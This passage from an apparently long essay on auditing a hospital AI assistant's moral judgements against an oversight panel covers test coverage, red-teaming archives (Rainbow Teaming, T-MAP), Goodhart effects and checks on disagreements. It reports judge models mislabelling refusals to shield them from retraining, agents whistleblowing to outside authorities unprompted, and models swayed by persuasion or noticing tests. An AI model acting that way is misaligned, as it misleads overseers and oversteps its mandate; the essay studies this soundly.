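How much this matters depends on how many factors must combine to produce a typical disagreement. For software, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that most failures are caused by one or two factors, progressively fewer by three or more, and nearly all by at most six. It concludes that testing every combination of four to six factors gives strong assurance. The table below shows what that would require at the hospital, at ten minutes a case. The case counts are minimums, and real test suites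 are usually larger.

| Combinations covered | How many exist | Cases needed, at least | Panel time, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors | 448 | 21 | 3.5 hours |
| Three factors | 3,584 | 64 | 11 hours |
| Four factors | 17,920 | 256 | 43 hours |
| Six factors | 114,688 | 4,096 | 683 hours |
| All eight | 65,536 | 65,536 | 10,923 hours |

The surrogate could score the larger suites and leave only the most suspicious cases to the panel. Most software failures involve few factors, but this may not hold for moral verdicts. *TestifAI* (2026), which deals with tests of deep learning systems, describes it as an assumption of the method. Moral rules often have several conditions. A clinician might allow a breach of confidentiality only if the harm is serious, likely and preventable and the patient has already been asked. If the assistant drops one of those conditions, its verdict differs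 from the clinician's only when the other three hold and the dropped one doesn't, so finding the difference takes a particular combination of four factors.

The guarantee also depends on how the designers define the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for systems that answer questions about images. If the hospital suspects that promises and refusals interact, it can merge them into one factor with 16 levels. Pairwise coverage will then include every combination of promise, refusal and any third factor. *M³-Test* judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes instead of by its coverage alone, partly because earlier work on neural networks found that tests could activate more of a network's units without becoming better at finding defects. Similarly, the hospital's suite could easily cover every pair with thirty cases that are unlikely to expose a disagreement.

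### Lists of values

Investigators can also describe a case by the values it brings into conflict. The 3,307 values that Zhang and colleagues used form 5,466,471 pairs, so their random sample of 150,000 covered 2.7% of them. The same values form about six billion combinations of three, which is too many to test one by one.

Although the sample included only 2.7% of the pairs, it was likely to catch disagreements that showed up in many of them. Each value appeared in about 90 sampled pairs, so a model with an odd attitude to one value had many chances to show it. If any of a hundred related pairs would reveal a disagreement, the chance of sampling at least one of them was about 94%. The chance was only 2.7% for a disagreement confined to a single pair.

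With a shorter list of values, a panel could cover every pair. For part of their analysis, Zhang and colleagues grouped values into 26 categories, which form only 325 pairs. The hospital's panel could judge one case for each pair in 54 hours. However, promise-keeping and confidentiality might end up in the same category, and then no case would test a conflict between them.

Any list has gaps, some of them predictable. Zhang and colleagues report that genuine biological and chemical risks are underrepresented in their scenarios because the models that wrote them refused many requests on dangerous subjects. If a model won't write about a patient planning to release a pathogen, the search misses the kind of extreme case in which a disagreement would do the most damage. The hospital should keep a record of refused requests, count them as uncovered, and have people write those cases.

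### Archives that keep the best case of each kind

Random pairs add variety to a search but don't direct it toward high scores. If the search keeps only its highest-scoring results, it tends to settle on one theme. *Quality-diversity* methods try to find results that are both varied and high-scoring. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. It divides the space into a grid and keeps the best solution found so far in each cell. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan et al., 2024) applied it to language models, using a grid with risk categories on one axis and attack styles on the other.

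The hospital could make a grid from five kinds of harm (violence, infection, hereditary disease, accident and psychological harm) and four reasons for silence (a promise, a refusal, a legal bar and fear of reprisals). The search then repeats three steps:

1. A model takes a case from a filled cell and rewrites it to fit another cell.
2. The surrogate and the assistant judge the new case, and investigators calculate the excess disagreement.
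3. The new case goes into its cell if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the case already there.

Cases about promises now compete only with each other, so they can't crowd out cases on other topics. The search can also use a good case from one cell as a starting point in the next, for example by changing a case about a bus driver who hides seizures into one about a surgeon who hides an infection. At the end, the panel judges 20 cases in a little over three hours.

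A search can fill much of the grid without finding many cases that fully succeed. *T-MAP* (2026) used such an archive to attack AI agents that work with software tools. One rival method also covered much of the grid, but mostly with attacks that had only partly worked. *T-MAP* adds that archive coverage is not a definitive measure of diversity, and it separately compared the 64 surviving prompts by the actions they led to, their vocabulary and their meaning. The hospital could more simply read its 20 cases side by side to check whether they are all effectively one case, such as the same letter to a sister with different diseases filled in.

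Recent successors differ in whether they use a fixed grid. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels each cell with the attack's strategy and encoding, so that people can read the archive and sort the problems in it. This suits a hospital that has to explain its results to clinicians. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) uses no fixed grid and groups prompts into "species" by how compatible their texts are. This lets unplanned groups form, which may help a search for unimagined cases, but a prompt's text is a doubtful guide to its moral content.

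### Distance in wording and distance in morals

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Investigators can measure the distance between the embeddings of two cases and choose a set that is well spread out. Zhang and colleagues used a greedy procedure that started from a random scenario and repeatedly added the one farthest from those already chosen, stopping when every remaining scenario was within 0.4 of a chosen one. This left about 300,000 scenarios. A weighted version multiplied each distance by the models' disagreement, which favours the more divisive of two similar scenarios.

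Their examples at 0.4 show how much two scenarios can still overlap. In both, a parent has an opportunity at a start-up that would mean 70-to-80-hour weeks, a child who wants a football coach and a distressed spouse. One parent would run a renewable energy start-up and has a daughter, while the other would co-found a start-up and has a son. As the researchers say, models may still answer the two differently, but morally the cases are nearly the same.

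The opposite error, discarding a case because its wording is close to another's, is worse. "The patient agreed to the letter" and "the patient never agreed to the letter" are nearly the same sentence. When Schröder and colleagues replaced a neighbour with a mosquito, they changed one word and reversed people's average judgement. A procedure that discards near-duplicates could have removed one of those versions.

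Investigators can reduce the problem by having a model rewrite each case as a bare statement of who stands to gain or lose what, who agreed to what and who promised what, then embedding that statement. Two workplace conflicts with the same structure should then have similar embeddings. However, the model has to select the morally relevant details, and if it shares the assistant's blind spot, it will leave out the one that matters. Measuring spread in embedding space helps remove obvious repeats, but a high spread shouldn't reassure investigators about the assistant's values.

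### Estimating what a generator has yet to produce

A generator that has written 1,000 cases may have many more kinds of case to offer, or almost none. There is a simple way to tell, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Investigators sort the cases into kinds and count the kinds that appear exactly once. If there are *n* cases and *f*₁ of them are the only one of their kind, then

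probability that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ *f*₁ / *n*.

If 40 of 1,000 cases are each the only one of their kind, about 4% of further cases will be of kinds that haven't come up yet. If we remove any one case, its kind still appears among the other 999 unless the case was one of the 40. So 4% of the cases would be of a new kind to someone who had seen all the others, and the next case should have about the same chance of being of a new kind.

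The estimate assumes that each case is an independent draw from the same generator, so it can't be applied to an archive or a steered search, where each case is built from earlier ones. It also depends on how the investigators sort cases into kinds. If they count every letter to a relative as one kind, few kinds will appear only once, and the generator will seem to have almost nothing new left to produce.

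More importantly, the 4% describes only the generator's output. A model that never writes about epidemics could still have an estimate of zero. Since models favour different topics, several generators could each have an estimate near zero and still differ widely in what they cover. The hospital can check for this by asking its clinicians to write 100 cases. If 15 of these are of kinds that the generator never produced in 1,000 attempts, the 4% is a poor guide to what the assistant will meet on the wards. An unseen kind of case is also not necessarily one where the verdicts differ, so estimating an upper limit on the rate of disagreement takes different statistics.

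### Why agreement can end at the extremes

A case can be new because nobody has combined its parts before, or because one part is far outside the usual range. There is a general reason to expect verdicts to diverge in the second kind of case. Scott Alexander (2018) argues in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* that people learn moral concepts from ordinary examples on which every moral system agrees. Donating to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, whether morality is based on welfare, God or rights. These examples don't determine which system a person has learned. Two people could agree on 99.9% of questions and not notice that their concepts differ until they consider a world that someone can remake entirely to fit a single principle.

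Suppose, for example, that the hospital is considering a policy of breaking the confidences of *n* patients to warn their relatives, and everyone agrees about the facts. The assistant values the policy at 2*n*, because each warning does a fixed amount of good. The overseers value it at 2*n* − 0.02*n*², because they think that breaking many confidences is worse than the sum of the individual breaches.

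| Patients | Assistant's value | Overseers' value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +1.98 |
| 10 | +20 | +18 |
| 50 | +100 | +50 |
| 100 | +200 | 0 |
| 200 | +400 | −400 |

For a single patient, the two differ by 1%. If they answer only "permissible" or "wrong", they agree on every policy involving fewer than 100 patients. At 200 patients, their valuations are equal in size but opposite in sign. Last year's queries show almost none of this disagreement because each was about a single patient.

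*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies the ways in which a measure stops tracking a goal once someone optimises for the measure. In *extremal Goodhart*, selecting for high values of the measure leads to cases where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. The paper describes two versions. In *model insufficiency*, the measure always left something out, but the omission was too small to notice in the ordinary range. The table is an example, with 0.02*n*² as the missing part. In a *change of regime*, the relationship holds exactly up to some boundary and then changes. Overseers who apply one standard to individual patients and another in a declared emergency would have such a boundary.

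Graded ratings can reveal the model insufficiency version of extremal Goodhart early, because a gap of 10% at ten patients is already visible and grows steadily. The change of regime version gives no such warning. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the problem is hard to anticipate when behaviour changes sharply.

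The phrase "tails come apart" originally referred to something milder. *Why the tails come apart* (2015), by Gregory Lewis, uses an example in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness. The most intelligent person is then unlikely to be the richest, but will still be well off. Manheim and Garrabrant classify this as *regressional* Goodhart, where the measure is the goal plus some noise. Alexander doubts that the metaphor fits morality, since a religious believer would see a universe converted into euphoric nervous tissue as an abomination rather than a second choice. He prefers the metaphor of a map of the San Francisco area's trains, on which several lines share a route through the city and then run to opposite ends of the region.

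*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows mathematically when each picture applies, if we treat the overseers' rating as the goal and the assistant's as the measure. When the overseers' ratings and the discrepancy between the two ratings both follow bell curves, and the overseers' ratings vary more, the overseers also rate highly the cases that the assistant rates highest. But the two ratings become less correlated towards the top. For instance, if the discrepancy is independent of the overseers' ratings and has half their standard deviation, the correlation is 0.89 across all cases but about 0.53 among the assistant's top 1%.

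The outcome can be much worse if the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that huge discrepancies are far more common than they would be under a bell curve. An extremely high rating from the assistant is then mostly discrepancy. In one example that Majka and El-Mhamdi construct, large discrepancies tend to go with low values of the goal, and as the measure rises without limit, the goal falls to its minimum. They chose that dependence to show what is possible, so the example isn't evidence that real assistants behave this way. But it does mean that the hospital can't determine which of these outcomes it faces from a high correlation on ordinary cases, and has to test the extremes directly.

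### Raising one factor at a time

The most efficient way to cover novel and extreme cases is escalation. Investigators start with a case on which the AI system and its overseers agree, then change one factor step by step until both have changed their verdicts. They record the point at which each verdict changed.

In the threat case, both sides permit disclosure of a danger that is hours away. The investigators can push the harm back to next week, next year and so on up to 50 years, first without a promise of silence and then with one. The results might look like this:

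| | Overseers permit disclosure if the harm is | Assistant permits disclosure if the harm is |
|---|---|---|
| No promise | Within 30 years | Within 30 years |
| Promise given | Within 20 years | Within a week |

This is more useful than a list of mismatches. It shows that the verdicts differ for promised patients whenever the harm is between a week and 20 years away, a range that includes most hereditary disease. It also shows that the promise shortens the overseers' cutoff by ten years and the assistant's thirty-year cutoff by nearly the full thirty.

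If the ladder has 16 steps and both sides permit disclosure at the bottom, four questions will find the threshold, because each halves the remaining range. This works only if the verdict changes once along the ladder. An assistant might permit disclosure of both immediate and very remote harms but not of those in between, so investigators should try a few widely spaced steps before they start halving the range.

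Testing the overseers takes more care than testing the assistant. Someone who has just approved of ten steps may approve of the eleventh to stay consistent, so each panel member should see only a few steps, in random order, and the assistant should get each step in a fresh conversation. Panel members will also have different thresholds. If half of them stop at 5 years and half at 35, the average of 20 is no one's threshold, so the hospital should report the spread.

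Raising one factor far enough changes others too. A disease that threatens one sister is a private matter, but a disease that threatens a million people also involves public health law and the press, and readers may not believe the scenario. If the verdicts start to differ at that point, the number of people may not be the reason. If they never differ, the investigators should record how far they raised the number, since "no difference up to 10,000 people" is more useful than "no difference".

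### Whether far-fetched cases count

Escalation eventually produces cases that no clinician will meet, and philosophers have long disagreed about how much weight verdicts on such cases deserve. R. M. Hare, a British moral philosopher, made the classic case against relying on such verdicts in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He argued that people's moral intuitions come from an upbringing that prepared them for the situations they were likely to meet. An intuition that promises are sacred may guide a doctor well throughout a career and still be worthless in a case where breaking one would save a city. Hare still allowed strange examples, but he held that people have to reason about them and can't treat their immediate reactions as evidence.

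Readers may also be unable to judge the case as written. They may be told that a warning is certain to work and that nobody will ever learn of it, yet still half-believe that it might fail or that someone might find out. Fränken and colleagues suspected a similar problem even with their ordinary stories.

Others defend far-fetched cases because ordinary ones involve many moral considerations at once. In a real hospital, breaking a promise to a patient also damages trust, upsets the patient and sets a precedent, so a verdict against it doesn't show which of these matters to the person judging. Invented cases can separate such considerations. In a famous example from Judith Jarvis Thomson's *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), a person wakes up connected to an unconscious violinist who will die without nine months' use of their kidneys. The violinist is a person with a right to life, so the reader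 can focus on whether that right includes the use of someone else's body. Frances Kamm's *Intricate Ethics* (2007) relies throughout on verdicts about highly artificial cases, on the view that they can reveal principles people follow without being able to state them.

Shelly Kagan's *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) raises a problem for this approach that applies even if our intuitions are reliable. A factor that matters in one pair of cases may matter differently in others, because its weight may depend on what else is present. For example, keeping a promise might matter a great deal when nothing else is at stake, but not at all when someone's life is at risk.

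Schröder and colleagues' odd scenarios partly support both sides. People's ratings of them varied more, as Hare would expect. But on average people did not object to closing a lift door on a mosquito, which is a sensible response to a case that nobody's upbringing covered.

The hospital can use such cases without settling the argument. A strange case can point to a difference between the assistant and its overseers, which investigators can then look for in more ordinary cases. Suppose a patient with no family gets a clinician to promise confidentiality and dies an hour later, and nobody could ever discover that the clinician broke the promise. The panel calls disclosure permissible and the assistant calls it wrong. The investigators can now put the ordinary facts back one at a time: the patient lives for another month, a nurse overheard the promise, a relative might ask. If the disagreement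 remains after all these changes, it no longer depends on a far-fetched case. If it disappears as soon as anyone could find out, it concerns only secret breaches. That would hardly affect the assistant's advice to clinicians, though it might matter a good deal if the assistant handled records that nobody else reads.

If a case can't be restated in realistic terms, the overseers' verdict on it should carry little weight unless they give the same answer when asked again a week later. Impossible cases also differ from those that could arise later. Whole-genome tests for a patient's relatives would have seemed far-fetched to a clinician in 1950, but they now exist.

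### When the overseers have no verdict

In some cases, the overseers have no view at all. Alexander describes this happening to him. His moral sense amounts to following all the train lines at once, so every destination seems repugnant after they divide. He regards this as a problem for people who, like him, think ethics is about our own conception of morality. But it is a problem for comparing verdicts whatever ethics is about, because the overseers have to reach a verdict before anyone can compare it with the assistant's.

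Suppose a company can use one patient's genome to identify 3,000 distant relatives on a genealogy website who may carry a dangerous variant. May the hospital write to all of them against the patient's wishes? The panel has never considered anything like this, and half its members say they don't know.

The hospital can break the case into parts on which people do have views. May it write to one sister, or to one fourth cousin? May it use information that someone put on a website for another purpose? Does it matter that 3,000 letters will make the patient easy to identify? If the panel would allow both letters and the use of the website, and isn't concerned about the patient being identified, it has a basis for a verdict. If it objects only to using the website, the investigators have found the source of the difficulty. As Kagan warned, the parts may weigh differently together, so the members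 should look at the whole case again before anyone records a verdict for them.

Panel members can also argue from analogous cases. Each member names the closest case they are already sure about and explains the important difference. One might choose contact tracing, where health officials warn strangers about an infection without asking the patient, while another might choose a clinic that sells its mailing list. If their analogies support opposite answers, the members probably disagree about which analogy to use, and the panel can discuss that directly. The assistant should not suggest the analogies, because whoever chooses them has a lot of influence over the answer.

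A verdict the panel reached this way is less secure than one members gave independently and repeated a week later. The hospital should label the panel's verdict as derived and treat a mismatch with the assistant as a reason to think further rather than as a confirmed disagreement.

If neither method works, the right entry is "undecided", with the date and the considerations on each side. A surrogate may struggle to predict this answer, as the models in the kidney study did. *CLASH* tested 14 models on how people with particular values would decide, using 345 high-stakes dilemmas and 3,795 perspectives on them. When the person would be ambivalent, GPT-5 was right 24% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 51%. Both models are now old, but one of the faults the study identified, committing to an answer too early, is particularly unhelpful in a surrogate for people who are undecided.

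The hospital should report how many cases are undecided in each part of the space. If the panel is undecided on 30 of the 40 most extreme cases, generating more such cases will reveal little about the assistant until the overseers have worked out what they think.

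## Deciding whether a found disagreement is a difference in values

When a search ends, the hospital has a list of cases on which its assistant and its panel appear to disagree. Before anyone retrains the assistant, investigators have to find out which cases reflect a difference in values. They can use five checks, starting with the one that takes the least effort, to rule out noise, misreading, different beliefs about the facts, reactions to irrelevant features of the story, and mistakes by the overseers. This sorting is most of the work of a search, because most of the cases are likely to be false alarms.

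### How many flagged cases are real

Suppose 1% of 10,000 generated cases contain a value disagreement, and a judge model catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Value disagreement | No value disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged cases, or about 15%, are real disagreements. At ten minutes a case, the panel would need almost 98 hours to review them all and would spend more than 80 of those hours on false alarms. A judge that caught every real disagreement would raise the share of real cases only to 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise it to 48%.

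A second judge can help a lot. Before any flag, the odds that a case is real are 1 to 99. One flag multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.05 = 18, giving 18 to 99, or 15%. If a second judge with the same error rates also flags the case, the odds rise to 324 to 99, or 77%. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) derive this rule in *Agentic Security* for AI systems that test software for weaknesses, and add that the benefit disappears once the two judges' errors correlate. They also warn against recording a case as safe because a judge could not score it, since such cases tend to be the most evasive and severe.

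Two judges could easily make the same errors if they share values with each other or with the assistant. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave judge models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instructions on ethical grounds, such as an objection to mass surveillance. The judges only had to say whether the model had followed the instructions, so the right label was "non-compliant". In one version, the prompt said that developers would use transcripts with this label to train the behaviour out of future models. Claude Opus 4.8 then gave the wrong label in 74.4% of its calls. When the prompt said this about the opposite label instead, the figure fell to 3.3%. Four models from other developers gave wrong labels in 1% to 14% of calls in the first version. This is not a fair ranking, because the researchers picked subjects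 that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

The hospital should therefore define its labels strictly, let judges decline to answer, and not tell them what the labels are for. In tests by Lynch and colleagues, a stricter definition cut Claude Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to label far more often.

### Repeat and reword the case

To rule out noise, investigators first ask the assistant about the case again, perhaps 20 times in fresh conversations, to see how much its answers vary by chance. They then try several wordings that keep every relevant fact.

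*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* measured this for four models from 2024 and early 2025. When researchers repeated a question unchanged, the models gave a different verdict about 8% of the time. Small edits to the question changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than repetition did, while a change in point of view changed 24.3%. Removing the fixed list of verdicts and asking for advice changed 55%. The share of answers that put the blame on the narrator alone fell from 38% to 9%, because the models tended to offer support and practical suggestions instead. Clinicians usually ask for advice, so the hospital should check that a disagreement it found with fixed labels also appears in ordinary questions.

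Rewording can have a much larger effect when the system has to act. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put nine models in charge of three simulated tasks. In one, a chemical plant was leaking and an engineer wanted the model to intervene, but its instructions were to wait for a manager's approval. The researchers worded each scenario five ways at each of five levels of severity, and ran every version 100 times. In the worst case, rewording alone shifted Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of acting by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points on at least one scenario.

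*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found more consistency. It gave five models two wordings of each of ten dilemmas, and every model reached the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their results are compatible, because ten pairs are too few to give a precise rate and the 99-point shift is an extreme from a study of conflicting instructions. A model may give steady verdicts on described cases and still act erratically when its instructions conflict.

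Libert and colleagues separate the effect of wording from chance by subtracting the variance that sampling alone would produce, which is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for a model that chooses an action at rate *p* over *n* runs. Suppose the assistant is run 100 times on each of five wordings and calls the letter wrong in 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of runs. With an average rate of 50%, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 5 points, but the actual figure is 32, so almost all of the variation comes from the wording.

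Such a result has two possible explanations, according to Libert and colleagues. The assistant may have a settled policy that the wording obscures, or it may have no policy apart from its reactions to particular wordings. In the second case, asking more often won't uncover the assistant's real verdict, because it doesn't have one. The hospital should then report how often the assistant objects under each wording, rather than describe the result as a difference in values.

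The panel also needs to give its verdict more than once, on different days. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* points out that people's answers may depend on passing moods or on influences that researchers don't track, so three answers given in one afternoon could all reflect the same mood. If a member departs from their usual answer 15% of the time, which is within the range Keswani and colleagues found, the majority of three independent answers will match their usual one 94% of the time.

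### Ask both sides to restate the case

Two parties can each give consistent verdicts while judging what are, in effect, different cases. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) describes three reasons why people label the same text differently: the text is ambiguous, the instructions are unclear, or the people differ in what they know or how they understand the task. All three could affect the genetic case. "Write to the sister" might or might not mean naming the patient, "wrong" could mean immoral or unlawful, and a panel member might not know that screening exists for this cancer.

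After giving its verdict, each side therefore writes down what has happened, what the clinician proposes to do and what question it was answering. The verdict should come first because asking for an explanation before it changed 23% of the verdicts in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. An investigator compares these restatements with the original case, rewrites any unclear passage in the case, and asks both sides again. If they now agree, the disagreement came from a misreading.

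In some tasks, removing ambiguity removes most of the disagreement. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) reports an experiment in which people judged how ambiguous sentences related in meaning to other sentences. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, rose from 0.12 to 0.67 when the researchers replaced the ambiguous sentences with versions that had a single meaning. People could also recognize ambiguity when asked about it, accepting genuine alternative readings as plausible 97% of the time and a false one 47% of the time. The hospital can therefore show panel members the assistant's restatement and ask whether the text allows it.

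Adding detail can also increase disagreement. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had groups rate the similarity of words and the toxicity of online comments, and measured each person's uncertainty separately from the disagreement between people. For the most ambiguous tenth of items, extra context reduced ambiguity by 21% and 26% in the two tasks. For the most disputed tenth, guidelines that came out of a discussion reduced disagreement by 22% and 11%. But adding context to every item increased overall disagreement by about 2% and 4%. Perhaps some people had been unsure about an item and found they had a firm opinion once they understood it. Clarifying a case may also increase disagreement within the panel, so investigators should not assume that a good rewrite will bring the verdicts closer.

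### Stipulate the facts

The two sides may understand the case and share the same values but still disagree because they expect different consequences. Suppose both value the sister's screening at 40 points and keeping the promise to the patient at 10. The letter is then worth sending if the chance that the sister acts on it is above 25%. The panel would send it because it puts that chance at 50%, for an expected benefit of 20 points, while the assistant would not because it puts the chance at 20%, for an expected benefit of 8.

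To check whether a disagreement comes from different beliefs about the facts, investigators ask each side what it expects to happen and which law it thinks applies. They then add the disputed facts to the case and ask both sides for new verdicts, once using the panel's estimates and once using the assistant's. If the two sides agree under either set of facts, their original disagreement came from their beliefs. If the assistant still objects when the case states that the letter is lawful and certain to get the sister screened, a difference in values becomes more likely.

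Models don't always take such facts into account. Libert and colleagues also wrote versions of their scenarios in which added facts settled the matter, so that everyone affected preferred one option and everyone in authority permitted it. In one scenario, a customer asked a financial company's agent about its data policy. The legal team then reported errors in the agent's internal documents, and the customer decided to read the policy online. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes chose to give the details anyway. It chose the agreed option in a little over 70% of the settled versions of this scenario, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4 always chose it, although its answers to the unsettled versions were erratic.

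If the assistant's verdict doesn't change after it is given a new fact, this could mean that it holds a firm value or that it ignored the fact. Investigators can ask both the assistant and the panel for another restatement to see whether they took in the fact.

### Change one factor at a time

Once the facts are settled, investigators can compare pairs of cases that differ in one respect to find the feature that drives the verdict. Anthropic used this method to study whistleblowing when it first released Petri. In earlier audits, some models had reported apparent wrongdoing on their own initiative.

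The researchers made each model an autonomous agent in a fictional organisation and gave it a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting. Evidence of wrongdoing lay deep in the files. The researchers avoided instructions that hinted at whistleblowing, such as "ensure regulatory compliance", and used ordinary goals such as protecting shareholders' interests. From transcripts of Claude Sonnet 3.7, they identified four factors that might matter, then varied them across several models. They counted only the most flagrant whistleblowing, which the judge scored 9 or 10 out of 10.

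| Factor | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Whether the model pursued a goal by itself or reported to a user | Models acting alone were much more likely to blow the whistle, while those with a user usually just told the user |
| Leadership | Whether senior managers were involved | Models went to outside authorities only when managers clearly were, and otherwise preferred to raise the matter internally |
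| Narrative cues | Whether the files contained lines such as "The FDA cannot find out about this" | A measurable effect only on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Wrongdoing | Whether the organisation did anything harmful | Models blew the whistle less often when the conduct was harmless, but some still did |

The last result is the most useful for interpreting disagreements. In one harmless version, a company dumped clean water into the ocean. According to the files, this was safe, but they also contained messages about keeping it "under wraps". Models sometimes reported the company anyway. They also reported other harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models were partly playing a role in a story where exposing a secret was the natural next step.

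A search that used only cases of real pollution would have missed this. It would have shown the model reporting polluters when its overseers would not, and the obvious conclusion would be that the model values public safety above loyalty to its employer. The harmless cases suggest, but don't prove, that some of this behaviour is a response to how the story is structured. The model might reasonably suspect that a company that is secretive about its water is lying about what's in it, or it might regard secrecy as wrong in itself, which would be a value.

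Investigators can separate these explanations by varying the secrecy and the harm independently. If the model reports clean water only when someone hides it, they can add an independent laboratory test confirming that the water is clean. If the reports stop, the model doubted the company's word. If they continue, the model may object to secrecy itself or may be acting out the story the scenario suggests. To tell which, investigators can place the secret in a duller setting, such as a footnote in a budget. The hospital can test the genetic case in a similar way by replacing a tearful bedside promise with a ticked box on a consent form. An assistant that objects only to breaking the tearful promise may be reacting to the drama.

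A low rate of whistleblowing needs care too. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers made the scenarios more realistic, partly by surrounding the evidence with mundane material. Several models then took less initiative. Transcripts suggested that some had overlooked the evidence, so they had not made a moral choice at all. (Models that recognise a test may also change their behaviour, which is a separate problem.)

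Raising one factor in steps gives another clue. In a scenario by Libert and colleagues, an agent could sell a confused elderly customer a more expensive plan. As the price rose, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from recommending the sale 96% of the time to 2%, as one would expect if it was weighing the cost to the customer. GPT-5.4 became less likely to recommend the sale up to the fourth price but more likely at the fifth, which suggests that something besides the price affected its decision.

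### Show each side the other's reasons

The final check is for mistakes by the overseers. Investigators return the case to the panel with the best reasons for each verdict, and members answer again in private. A member might realise they overlooked the promise or decided a similar case differently last month. If the panel then adopts the assistant's verdict, its original verdict was probably a mistake.

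A well-written argument can also persuade people of something false, so investigators should rewrite both sets of reasons in the same plain style, at the same length, without revealing who gave them. They can also run a control in which the assistant argues against verdicts that it and the panel share. If 30% of members switch sides in the control and 35% in the disputed case, the switches in the disputed case are very weak evidence that the assistant's reasons are good. Members who change their minds should say what they had missed.

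Investigators can also put the panel's reasons to the assistant, but a concession is weak evidence because models concede so easily. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models questions before and after a task. In some tasks, two models debated or one tried to persuade the other, over up to ten rounds, and the questions covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety issues. In other tasks, the models read or researched political material, and the questions were 51 political ones. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

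| | Debate | Persuasion with information | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |

The models' choices of action changed too, by 40.6% for GPT-5 after a debate. Stated opinions tended to shift in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. These models are now several generations old. The researchers also chose safety requests that one model accepted and another refused, so a model could easily have answered many of the questions either way. The percentages probably include some changes that would have happened without any argument.

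The hospital needs to know whether the assistant responds to the quality of an argument, since it is reasonable to change one's mind after a good one. To test this, the hospital can have one simulated clinician argue for the letter and another argue against it, in separate conversations and with equally strong arguments, and then repeat both conversations with deliberately poor arguments. If the assistant comes to agree with the clinician in all four conversations, it is agreeing with whoever is talking to it, regardless of how good the argument is.

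Training can make verdicts more consistent without making them more independent. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. A logic program had checked that nobody could fulfil both duties in any of them. The model wrote eight arguments at a time, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for those it judged best. After training, reversing the order of two options changed its verdict on ambiguous cases 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%.

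Its moral judgement did not improve. In 44.0% of the advice posts it read, it sided with whichever party told the story, compared with 45.3% before training. It accepted the user's framing more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%) and was slightly worse at picking out the moral of a fable. The researchers trained only one small model, once in each set-up, but the study shows that a verdict can stay the same after reordering and still depend on who tells the story. The hospital should therefore have the patient, the sister and the clinician each narrate the genetic case. If the assistant supports each of them in turn, it has no settled disagreement with the panel.

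### When the assistant may be right

Suppose the genetic case passes all of these checks. The assistant understands the case, accepts the stipulated facts, and objects to the letter however the case is worded, but only when the clinician made a promise. After each has read the other's reasons, the panel still approves of the letter and the assistant still objects. The hospital would then have found a value disagreement, and it would have to decide whose verdict to follow.

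One view is that the overseers' verdict is authoritative for this purpose, even if it may be mistaken. The panel, unlike the assistant, answers to patients, courts and regulators for what the hospital does. The search also needs a fixed standard, because if the standard changed whenever the assistant objected, no search could find a fault in the assistant. AI developers have adopted similar rules for their models' conduct. Lynch and colleagues report that OpenAI tells its models in the Model Spec not to act as enforcers of morality, and that Anthropic directs Claude in its constitution to raise concerns or decline a task instead of taking unauthorised action. On this view, the hospital should correct the assistant, though it can let the assistant state its objection. The drawback is that if the panel is wrong, correcting the assistant spreads the panel's mistake to every conversation the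 assistant has.

The other view is that a disagreement gives each side evidence that it may have made a mistake. Philosophers often discuss David Christensen's example of two friends who work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, with one getting $43 and the other $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, it seems that each should become less confident. Adam Elga defends giving a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own. Thomas Kelly objects that someone who reasoned correctly from the evidence need not give way just because an equally able person reasoned badly.

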